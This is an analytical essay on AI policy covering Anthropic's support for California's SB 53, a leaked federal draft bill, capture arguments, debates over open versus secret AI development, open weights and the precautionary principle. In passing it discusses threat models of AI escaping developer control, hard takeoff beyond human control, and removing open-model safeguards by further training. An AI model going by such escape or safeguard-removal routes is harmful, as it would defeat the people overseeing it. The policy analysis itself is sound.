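Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the investment firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in the company. Sacks dismissed him as a leading funder of lawsuits and dirty tricks against Trump, and Elon Musk, who ran the competing laboratory xAI, agreed with Sacks. Hoffman said Sacks obviously hadn't read his post. By this point the participants were arguing about each other, and nearly all of them had a financial stake in AI.

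Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, gave a more detached judgement in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of listening to companies, he concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about whether AI would keep improving gradually or start to improve itself. He also quoted the AI-safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought their example made it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Sincerity is only a partial defence against Sacks, though, because sincere advocates can still support a law that enriches others, as Yandle's Baptists did with the bootleggers.

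### What California's SB 53 requires

Clark was defending SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks before the essay appeared. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. Those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents to the state.

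The text of SB 53 offers little support for Sacks's accusation. Most AI startups build products on models that others have trained, so the law places no requirements on them. Many also buy access to Claude, so Anthropic would lose customers if they closed. States considered hundreds of other AI bills in 2025, on subjects from faked videos to hiring software, and some might well have burdened startups. To blame Anthropic for those bills, Sacks would need evidence that it had promoted them.

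A better case for capture would concern the large companies. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said that the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, while a big competitor with weaker practices would have to catch up. Anthropic may have wanted this for safety, for its own advantage, or for both. Any advantage was small, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion.

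The record of who supported SB 53 is also mixed. Encode, an advocacy group that was campaigning for AI safety laws before Anthropic backed any, co-sponsored it. Wiener, who wrote both bills, built SB 53 around the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress lobbied against it, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

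Anthropic helped draft SB 53. In his December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that the company had prepared an earlier, stronger text, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise until another large AI company was at least neutral. If this is right, the companies that resisted SB 53 shaped it at least as much as the one that endorsed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state and international AI laws up to June 2026, found a similar pattern in which the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's own practice became law. Regulated firms can thus shape rules in their own interest by opposing them, and people who look for capture only among a bill's supporters will miss this.

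The case of SB 53 doesn't settle whether the rules Anthropic has asked for since would serve the company. In June 2026 it published what it called an Advanced AI Framework and said it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules, with compulsory tests and audits and a government power to block dangerous models. This is closer to the licensing that Altman suggested in 2023, and it could cost developers much more than publishing a plan does. In August Sacks repeated his charge. Fortune explained it as the claim that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wanted, so they would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. His argument was stronger than it had been in 2025, but it depended on details that the company had not yet put into legal language.

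### The draft bill that leaked

Politico published that legal language on 16 October 2026. It was a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe its main provisions:

- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but no other agency or official could suspend one. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.
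- **The court's decision.** The judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.
- **Evaluators.** Independent evaluators would check the laboratories' models and practices, and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. They could certify themselves. The laboratory could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
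- **State laws.** The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced AI. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

Risk advocates compared this draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Both bills require outside evaluation and override much of the same state law. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, and it doesn't prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft might make dangerous models harder to stop. He also found improvements in it, including provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

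The objections to Anthropic's draft came from people the company might have expected to be allies. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a laboratory has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the result. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the risky securities the banks issued. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it required the judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Nat Purser, of the AI-auditing institute AVERI, wanted any federal law that replaces state laws to be able to change as AI does. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could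 never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

The provision on state laws looks especially awkward given Anthropic's record. The draft would have displaced SB 53, which the company had endorsed, and a newer Illinois law that Amodei calls the strongest in the country and says Anthropic was crucial in passing. According to Quartz (2026), the company had said in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own framework. A federal bill that copied the framework would meet this condition even if it were weaker than the state laws it would replace.

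### Anthropic's explanation

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft translated those ideas but left out some things the company wanted. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong national standard. He conceded that the wording on this subject was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

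Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered Cimino's explanation point by point. Cimino compared the blocking power to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and argued that a power this large needs a guard against abuse. Mowshowitz's main objection was that the government should take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI, unlike ordinary dangers such as workplace accidents, could be impossible to undo. He noted that the government had in effect already done this with Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that he thought had badly damaged relations with US allies. He took the risk of government abuse seriously, but thought Anthropic was putting its business first.

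Cimino also defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by saying that it came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses the numbers to define the risks that a company has to plan for and report on, while the draft would use them to define when the government may intervene. Commerce would also have to show that the danger was imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and reporting may be much too high for emergency intervention.

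Amodei took responsibility for the draft in his December post. He wrote that his staff should not have packaged it like a complete bill and that it overrode too much state law. He said he had not read it because he didn't regard it as a major attempt to pass legislation. His account makes a deliberate scheme on his part less likely, but the draft still shows what his policy staff were willing to offer Congress.

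His reason for sending these decisions to a court was that, in his experience, an agency with arbitrary power to block products often follows no disciplined procedure and may end up approving more than it should. He said an agency that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He acknowledged that this looks like a defence of Anthropic's commercial interests and that the company has biases, but asked critics not to dismiss the argument automatically.

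The argument justifies requiring an agency to give reasons, but not leaving a model in use until a judge has heard them. The US Food and Drug Administration has to follow set procedures, and companies can challenge it in court, yet it is famously strict, partly because a new drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Congress could likewise let an agency hold back a model at once and require the agency to persuade a judge within days. This would provide both the discipline Amodei wants and the speed Mowshowitz wants. Anthropic's draft instead kept the model in use during the delay, which benefits the developer and is what a company thinking of its own products would choose.

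Fear of the government may have influenced Anthropic's draft as much as profit did. Hashim thought the draft came from a company that a capricious administration had targeted and that now wanted to protect itself. That worry is legitimate, and a company could have it without wanting to disadvantage competitors. But it led to a proposal that was better at protecting Anthropic from its regulator than at protecting the public from the company.

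Opponents of regulation had almost the reverse complaint, because they didn't want the federal government to have more power to stop models. Cimino acknowledged that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't restrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. When Amodei later proposed tougher rules in November, the libertarian magazine Reason objected to the new power they would give officials. Its article *Anthropic's CEO Wants the Government To Decide Which AI Models Reach the Market* (2026) noted that he was asking for this only months after the Trump administration had targeted his company.

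### Evidence that would show capture

The leaked draft is evidence of self-protection, but it gives little support to Sacks's claim about startups. Its most criticised features, the high bar for blocking a model and the light control of evaluators, would not drive out small competitors. Lenient, cheap audits would help small developers.

Finding out that a company wrote a bill is easy, but it proves little by itself. Legislators often ask firms for wording because the firms know how their products work, and Amodei argues that Anthropic can foresee how a rule might backfire because it has trained and released models. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators can use a company's expertise and still make the decisions themselves.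 To detect capture, a reader would want to compare successive versions of a bill and see which changes the company requested and who benefited from them.

A bill's exemptions can help show whether it favors its sponsor. It would be very suspicious if a sponsor's revenue were just below the threshold, or if a bill excused existing models but made new entrants pass expensive tests. Anthropic is subject to SB 53's costlier requirements. Later bills need the same check, which should cover delays as well as expenses. Some rules that apply equally to every company can still help the leader. If every company had to wait three months between generations of AI, for example, the delay would cost the leading company money but might also preserve its lead.

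A match between a company's position and its commercial interest is the hardest evidence to interpret. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google added their names within days, after critics noticed their absence, but that Anthropic still refused. Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. Masnick argued that although Anthropic said it opposed a ban on such models, it wanted to ban everything that makes them good. Limits on open models would help Anthropic sell Claude, but a company that feared catastrophic misuse would also want them, so its refusal to sign fits both explanations. Nvidia's position suited its interest just as well, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

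Cases where safety and profit conflict are more informative. Anthropic opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, even though the proposal would have spared it from those laws, and its opposition contributed to its quarrel with the White House. In the leaked draft, it chose the weaker protection for the public. Hashim pointed out that a stronger bill was already before Congress at the time and that recent AI incidents had made strict rules more popular. The two episodes suggest that Anthropic follows its own interest only some of the time.

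In December, Amodei said that Anthropic would support mandatory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI that improves AI, and a power to delay models that fail on safety. Each of these measures could hold up a Claude release. Under his proposal, federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. A member of Congress or a state legislator could test these promises by writing a bill that lets an agency choose the auditors and stop a model before the court hearing, then asking Anthropic to endorse it.

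## Objections to secret development

More than twenty years before California required AI companies to publish safety plans, Hibbard argued that nobody should build a powerful AI in private. He mainly criticized SIAI. Advocates often replied that publishing a dangerous design would be worse than hiding it. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "openness" can mean several things. A project can publish its science, code, safety methods, goals or finished system and keep the rest secret.

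### Builders as the public's agents

*Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) objected to SIAI's attitude to government. SIAI expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". It trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem of Friendly AI. Hibbard thought history showed that relying on anyone's good intentions was dangerous, and he doubted that researchers would be in charge anyway. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion and to be given their owners' values, which would be profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. SIAI's guidelines let programmers decide what words such as "good" and "valid" meant, so an owner could choose definitions that suited it. Hibbard wanted a public agency to monitor AI development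 and enforce rules.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard inferred that SIAI saw building AI before anyone else as the only path to a safe one. The institute planned to prove mathematically that its AI's main goal would never change, but had published no details. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a small nonprofit beating Google, IBM or the Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they talked about it. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who received the same threat after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. But Hibbard noted that the government had since largely stopped suppressing cryptography research, which suggests that such secrecy doesn't last.

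Hibbard made his fullest argument in *Open Source AI*, a paper he gave at the first AGI conference in 2008. The paper starts from the relation between agents and the people they represent, such as legislators and voters, or company directors and shareholders. Agents may be tempted to serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Superhuman AI would affect everybody, so its designers and funders are in effect humanity's agents, whether or not they accept the role. The stakes would also make the temptation unusually strong. Hibbard concluded that law and public opinion should treat AI builders as agents and require them to be transparent, including about their designs.

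He also argued that if nobody can prove that an AI will stay friendly, the next best protection is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in its design. Even a proof may contain mistakes, and mathematicians find mistakes best when a proof is public. As evidence that openness works in practice, he cited his own software for displaying scientific data, which he had made open source from 1989. None of his fears about doing so came true, and he found the users generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal, and the software posed no danger comparable to that of a powerful AI.

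The comparison with agents supports inspection better than it supports publication. Depositors need to know that their bank is sound, but a government examiner can check that without publishing the combination to the vault. The argument about many readers does require access to the design, but access doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed passwords on a large share of the world's websites, was in open-source code for two years before anyone reported it. Today's AI is also harder to read than ordinary software, because its behavior depends mostly on billions of numerical settings, called weights. Outsiders with the weights can test a model and study its inner workings, but they can't read through it for bugs.

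Hibbard knew that open designs could help malicious or incompetent people. He wanted benign and competent people to outcompete them, and thought democratic governments had the resources to win if they had time to react. He expected that they would have time, because progress would be gradual up to human level and years or decades might then pass before an explosive rise in intelligence. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments have arguably been right to keep secret. He argued that rulers have reasons not to use nuclear weapons, because they would destroy wealth and lose legitimacy. They could use AI selfishly without losing either, and could also use it to stop everyone else from building their own.

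### Sharing as a strategy

On LessWrong, Tyler defended openness as a way to win the race. He feared that an organisation with dubious values would get far ahead of everyone else, and thought secrecy made that more likely. In his view, the history of computing showed that closed products led to monopolies and mostly benefited their sellers.

Tyler thought well-meaning teams should form a large network and share their work. He argued that because sharing requires a sacrifice, it gives other teams credible evidence of good intentions. A team that keeps secrets looks selfish, and the others will probably refuse it technical help. Tyler accepted that bad actors would get some of the shared code, but thought this would not make up for their exclusion from the network. He also thought secrecy was partly futile. He estimated that about 80% of the technical problem of machine intelligence was inductive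 inference, which means learning patterns from data and predicting what comes next. He expected software for this to be on every mobile device.

A commenter replied that openness by the good teams gives the bad ones an advantage, because the bad teams can copy everything the good teams publish, add their own discoveries and share nothing in return. The commenter called this a showstopper for open development.

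Each of them is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose building AGI takes 100 discoveries, five ordinary teams each make 10 a year, and a richer, secretive team makes 30. No two teams make the same discovery, and the ordinary teams can use whatever they share with one another.

| Arrangement | Secretive team finishes after | Ordinary teams finish after | Secretive team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
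| Nobody shares | 3.3 years | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| The five share, and the sixth copies everything | 1.25 years | 2 years | 9 months |
| The five share, and the sixth can use half of it | 1.8 years | 2 years | 2 months |

The commenter is right that a secretive team that copies perfectly stays ahead. But as Tyler said, sharing greatly reduces its lead, and if it can use less than 40% of what the other teams publish, they beat it. Copying takes skill, and a team without friends in the field may struggle with it. The drawback is that AGI arrives sooner in both cases that involve sharing, and the teams are much closer together when it does. Someone who fears an ambitious owner might accept this, while someone who fears an accident would rather have the extra years. Tyler said he was more worried about machines that work properly for somebody else than about accidents.

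His point about signals is weaker, because teams often benefit from sharing. Companies give away software to sell something that goes with it, and researchers like to work where they can publish. When a team gains from sharing, the others can infer little about its values from its choice to share.

### The exchange over "Should AI Be Open?"

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise similar to Tyler's. Altman said anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and he and Elon Musk expected that if many people had AIs, those AIs would restrain any single bad one. Alexander replied within days on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

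Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests gives Dr. Amoral the advantage. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and publishes them before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral, or anyone even more careless, can download them and switch the machine on. Alexander granted that openness would prevent a monopoly if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But if AI improved very rapidly, in a "hard takeoff", it would hardly matter who had a copy, because the machine would soon be beyond anyone's control. He did not think preventing a possible monopoly justified that risk.

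In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, privately accepted much of this. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI came closer, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment.

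A few weeks later, Hibbard, Goertzel and several colleagues published an article and a petition for transparent AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander's argument that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The AI would probably already use them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for explosive improvement. It would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. A project of that size would therefore be hard to hide, and governments could find and stop it if the public demanded it. Hibbard also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was really good. He compared secret AI to Volkswagen's emissions software, which did something different from what the company claimed while trade secrecy protected it from inspection.

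Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, credited Hibbard with noticing that the dispute depends on how people expect AGI to arrive. He argued that there is a reasonable case for secrecy if a fairly simple design would give anyone who "knows the trick" a dramatic lead, and if the group holding it deserves trust. The case is much weaker if AGI emerges from years of work on many different components, because big companies lose staff to one another and would struggle to keep such a system secret for so long, and because a large, varied community could improve its parts. Goertzel also thought that commercial goals would make a closed team overlook some risks, and that a closed military project could start an arms race. He admitted that he had no knockout argument for openness, but he called the supposed knockout argument for secrecy, that bad guys could take an open AI and kill everyone, a delusion.

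Alexander has since accepted much of the condition. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan because they didn't yet know about computing power, training and scaling. They wrongly assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone could become a leading developer. Hibbard had been arguing since 2003, correctly, that the most powerful AI would need enormously expensive computers. This forecast helps his case for openness less than it may seem to, because publishing the design doesn't give ordinary people an AI of their own if only a few institutions can afford to build the strongest AI. Hibbard didn't claim that it would. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world, and wanted transparency so that the public could supervise them.

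### What to publish

Bostrom, whose book had influenced Alexander, circulated a long analysis in 2016 titled *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. In it, he judges each form of openness separately by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

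Publishing science and source code has clear short-term benefits, because more people can use the results at little cost. Bostrom worried that if every team has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together at the end of the race. A team could then lose its lead by spending six months installing and testing safety controls, or by using a control method that slows its AI. Open code also makes a takeover by a small group less likely, but a world with many independent AI powers may be unable to agree on anything important. Bostrom doubted that numerous AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same open code might all have the same flaw.

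He also showed why openness can help small teams. Suppose an AI needs five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 40% chance of finding each one in the time available, and so about a 1% chance of finding all five. Ten such researchers working together have a better than 99% chance of finding each idea, and about a 97% chance of finding all five. If others have already published four of the ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 40%. Openness would help Dr. Amoral in the same way. But if computing power is the real obstacle, as Hibbard thought, openness about ideas gives more influence to whoever already has money and computers.

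Bostrom also thought that publishing science and code is less dangerous if advanced AI is still far away, because whatever a team publishes now would probably have spread by the time it mattered anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed. But a project that can close whenever it likes hasn't committed to sharing, and Bostrom pointed out that this removes one of the main reasons for wanting openness. Publishing data raises similar issues, with the added problem of users' privacy.

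Openness about safety methods seemed to him "unambiguously good", so long as it didn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety work, because a team can fool itself about safety more easily than about performance, which it can measure.

He saw both benefits and drawbacks in openness about capabilities (what a project's AI can do and how fast the project expects it to improve). Governments and the public could prepare better and might see when they need to step in, but rivals would learn how close the race is.

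He generally welcomed openness about goals, values and governance. Such openness favours projects whose aims many people share, and it gives rivals less reason to take risks, because they can see that they would still benefit if somebody else won. Hibbard's argument about agents is strongest for this kind of openness, and a company can publish its goals without helping anyone build a dangerous machine. But outsiders need some way to check that the published goals are the real ones.

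### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Bostrom's doubt about capabilities comes partly from the race model he built with Armstrong and Shulman. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The first is possible because a team may know its staff and budget without knowing how hard AGI is to build.

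Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams, where enmity is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The wider range in the last row means that skill matters more, compared with what a team can gain by cutting precautions.

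In the first row, a team that knows nothing has a 50% chance of winning if both teams take the same precautions. If it cuts its precautions by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. At an enmity of 1, a rival's win is worth nothing to the team and its own win is worth its safety level, s, so the cut gains it s points. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses half a point. Cutting stops being worthwhile when s falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, the gain is half as large, so it never exceeds the loss and both teams take full precautions.

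Knowledge lets teams take risks when those risks are most likely to help them win. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can probably win only by cutting precautions. When every team knows how capable all the teams are, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions too to stay ahead, whereas a leader without that information wouldn't know the rival was close.

Total ignorance is the safest case in the model, but secrecy can't produce it, because a team that hides its results still knows them. The practical choice is between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities can reduce the risk when enmity is lower and cutting precautions gives a large advantage, but it can increase the risk when enmity is high and skill matters more. The model also leaves out governments, which can't restrain a reckless project without knowing what it can do. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective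 Altruism Forum, adds that publicizing this result may itself do harm by encouraging a culture of secrecy that stops rivals from trusting one another.

### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually a benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to no longer publish all of its findings. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful because other researchers could learn from the consequences.

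Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, gave several reasons for keeping research private. The institute was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task. Nobody could tell in advance whether an insight of this kind would help only with safety or also help people build more capable AI, much as probability theory turned out to be essential to machine learning. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did little good.

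He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce criticism from other scientists, and leave donors with less evidence that its work was worth funding. On LessWrong, one reader thought the policy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a research field, while a commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions* found it sensible for people who needed to concentrate.

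Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had executed it badly. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing but had still been the right bet.

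Ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly, so secrecy may not have been to blame. But it did deny outsiders the chance to find a flaw early, which was the benefit Hibbard had claimed for openness. They still can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right. MIRI, which had once hoped to build AGI, said it was now working on safety, and nothing suggests otherwise, but the policy left other developers unable to check that it wasn't building a competing system.

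### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI tried a compromise in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. It at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and released their own copy. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards and the fear looks excessive, but the staged release gave researchers some months to study the model before everyone had it.

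The next year OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet but kept the model's weights private. It had moved from open to closed within five years, as Sutskever had suggested it should. This bears out Bostrom's warning that a policy of openness is a poor commitment to share if it can be reversed. It also gives some support to Tyler's suspicion of closed products, since safety and profit now both gave OpenAI reason to keep its models closed.

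In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos a limited release through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The public knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, so whatever the release's value as advertising, it was not secret development in the sense that worried Hibbard. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic was fairly open about capabilities and closed about almost everything else.

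Somebody still has to choose who gets the model in a limited release. At first the companies chose, and they often included their big customers. According to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the government had begun to make that choice by July, though a White House official said it did not approve private companies' releases. It had already asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The outright seizure Hibbard expected has not happened so far, but he was right that a government would not leave a small group in sole charge of something this powerful.

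In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) updates Hibbard's complaint. Training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, and the universities whose research made these models possible can barely access the best ones. If few outsiders can examine the strongest systems, the public depends on the companies' own accounts of how safe those systems are.

### Open weights in 2026

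The main dispute about openness now concerns model weights. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came close to the best American models, and some US officials considered restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Anthropic refused to sign, repeats Hibbard's argument about many readers almost exactly. It says that a broad community can find and fix weaknesses in open models, while closed ones can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The letter had 235 signatories by August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', but they concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

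The letter relies on a comparison with open-source software, in which a fixed bug stays fixed for everyone who updates. But someone who wants a dangerous model can keep the old copy or remove its safeguards by further training. Releasing weights also differs from publishing a design, which Goertzel and Hibbard defended in 2016 as fairly safe because building the system is slow and expensive. A developer that releases weights has already done that work and gives away the result.

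Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the opposite, because an attacker might be able to weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was more afraid of a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, which is close to what Hibbard feared in 2003. Mandatory tests might also help Anthropic's business, but they would at least replace a general argument about openness with evidence about particular models.

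Government restrictions on open models would hinder research, including research on safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

Alexander opposed openness in 2015 but is now neutral about open weights. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives people some time to see a danger coming. He expects criminals to misuse open models and governments to react after the first serious harm, before there is a catastrophe. He admits that this reasoning could fail with biological weapons, if AI improves so fast that the first attack is already huge. It would also fail if open developers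 caught up, and no government could then recall copies of their models.

American policy has so far favoured openness. In August the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary pre-release tests of closed models with leading cyber abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the plan left out American open-weight models, at least until they become more capable. If the tests are meant to catch dangers before release, the exemption should end well before open models reach leading cyber abilities, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

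The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). In November officials were considering a milder measure, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, would have to say so on their websites. Hibbard had also wanted companies to disclose what they use AI for, but his proposal covered every large system, whichever country it came from.

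## Objections to the precautionary principle

Some critics, whatever they think of the advocates' motives, object to mandatory tests and limits on open models because these would restrict AI before anyone has seen it cause a catastrophe. They see such measures as applying the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which the possibility of serious harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm. The principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and most of the arguments about it come from disputes over pollution and genetically modified crops.

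### Weak and strong forms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two texts as the usual examples. One is the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed to in 1992. Under its Principle 15, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This is the weak form of the precautionary principle. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it applies only to grave threats and cost-effective measures, and it doesn't specify what a government should do.

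The strong form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and campaigners at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor or reversible one. It also requires the person who proposes an activity, "rather than the public", to "bear the burden of proof". The strong form would require an AI developer to show that a model was safe before building or selling it. Under the Rio wording, a regulator would need some evidence of danger before acting, but that evidence could be incomplete.

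Many positions lie between these two. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets out four versions that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished, and adds one based on disclosure. AI rules can follow the same pattern:

| Version | What it requires | A comparable AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty alone must not stop regulators from acting | Legislators may pass a safety law before a catastrophe |
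| Disclosure | Those who expose people to a possible risk must tell them about it | Developers must publish safety plans, as under California's SB 53 |
| Margin of safety | Activity must stay below the level at which harm appears | Developers must stop well before a model could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Best available technology | Possible sources of serious harm need the best safeguards, unless their supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Developers must use the strongest known security and monitoring |
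| Prohibition | The activity is off limits until its supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody may build superintelligence until its developers show it is safe |

An objection to the last version may not work against the first two, so a critic who calls an AI law "precautionary" still has to say which version is wrong.

### Risks on every side

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, accepts the weak form of the principle. He calls it a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm before they accept any rule. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

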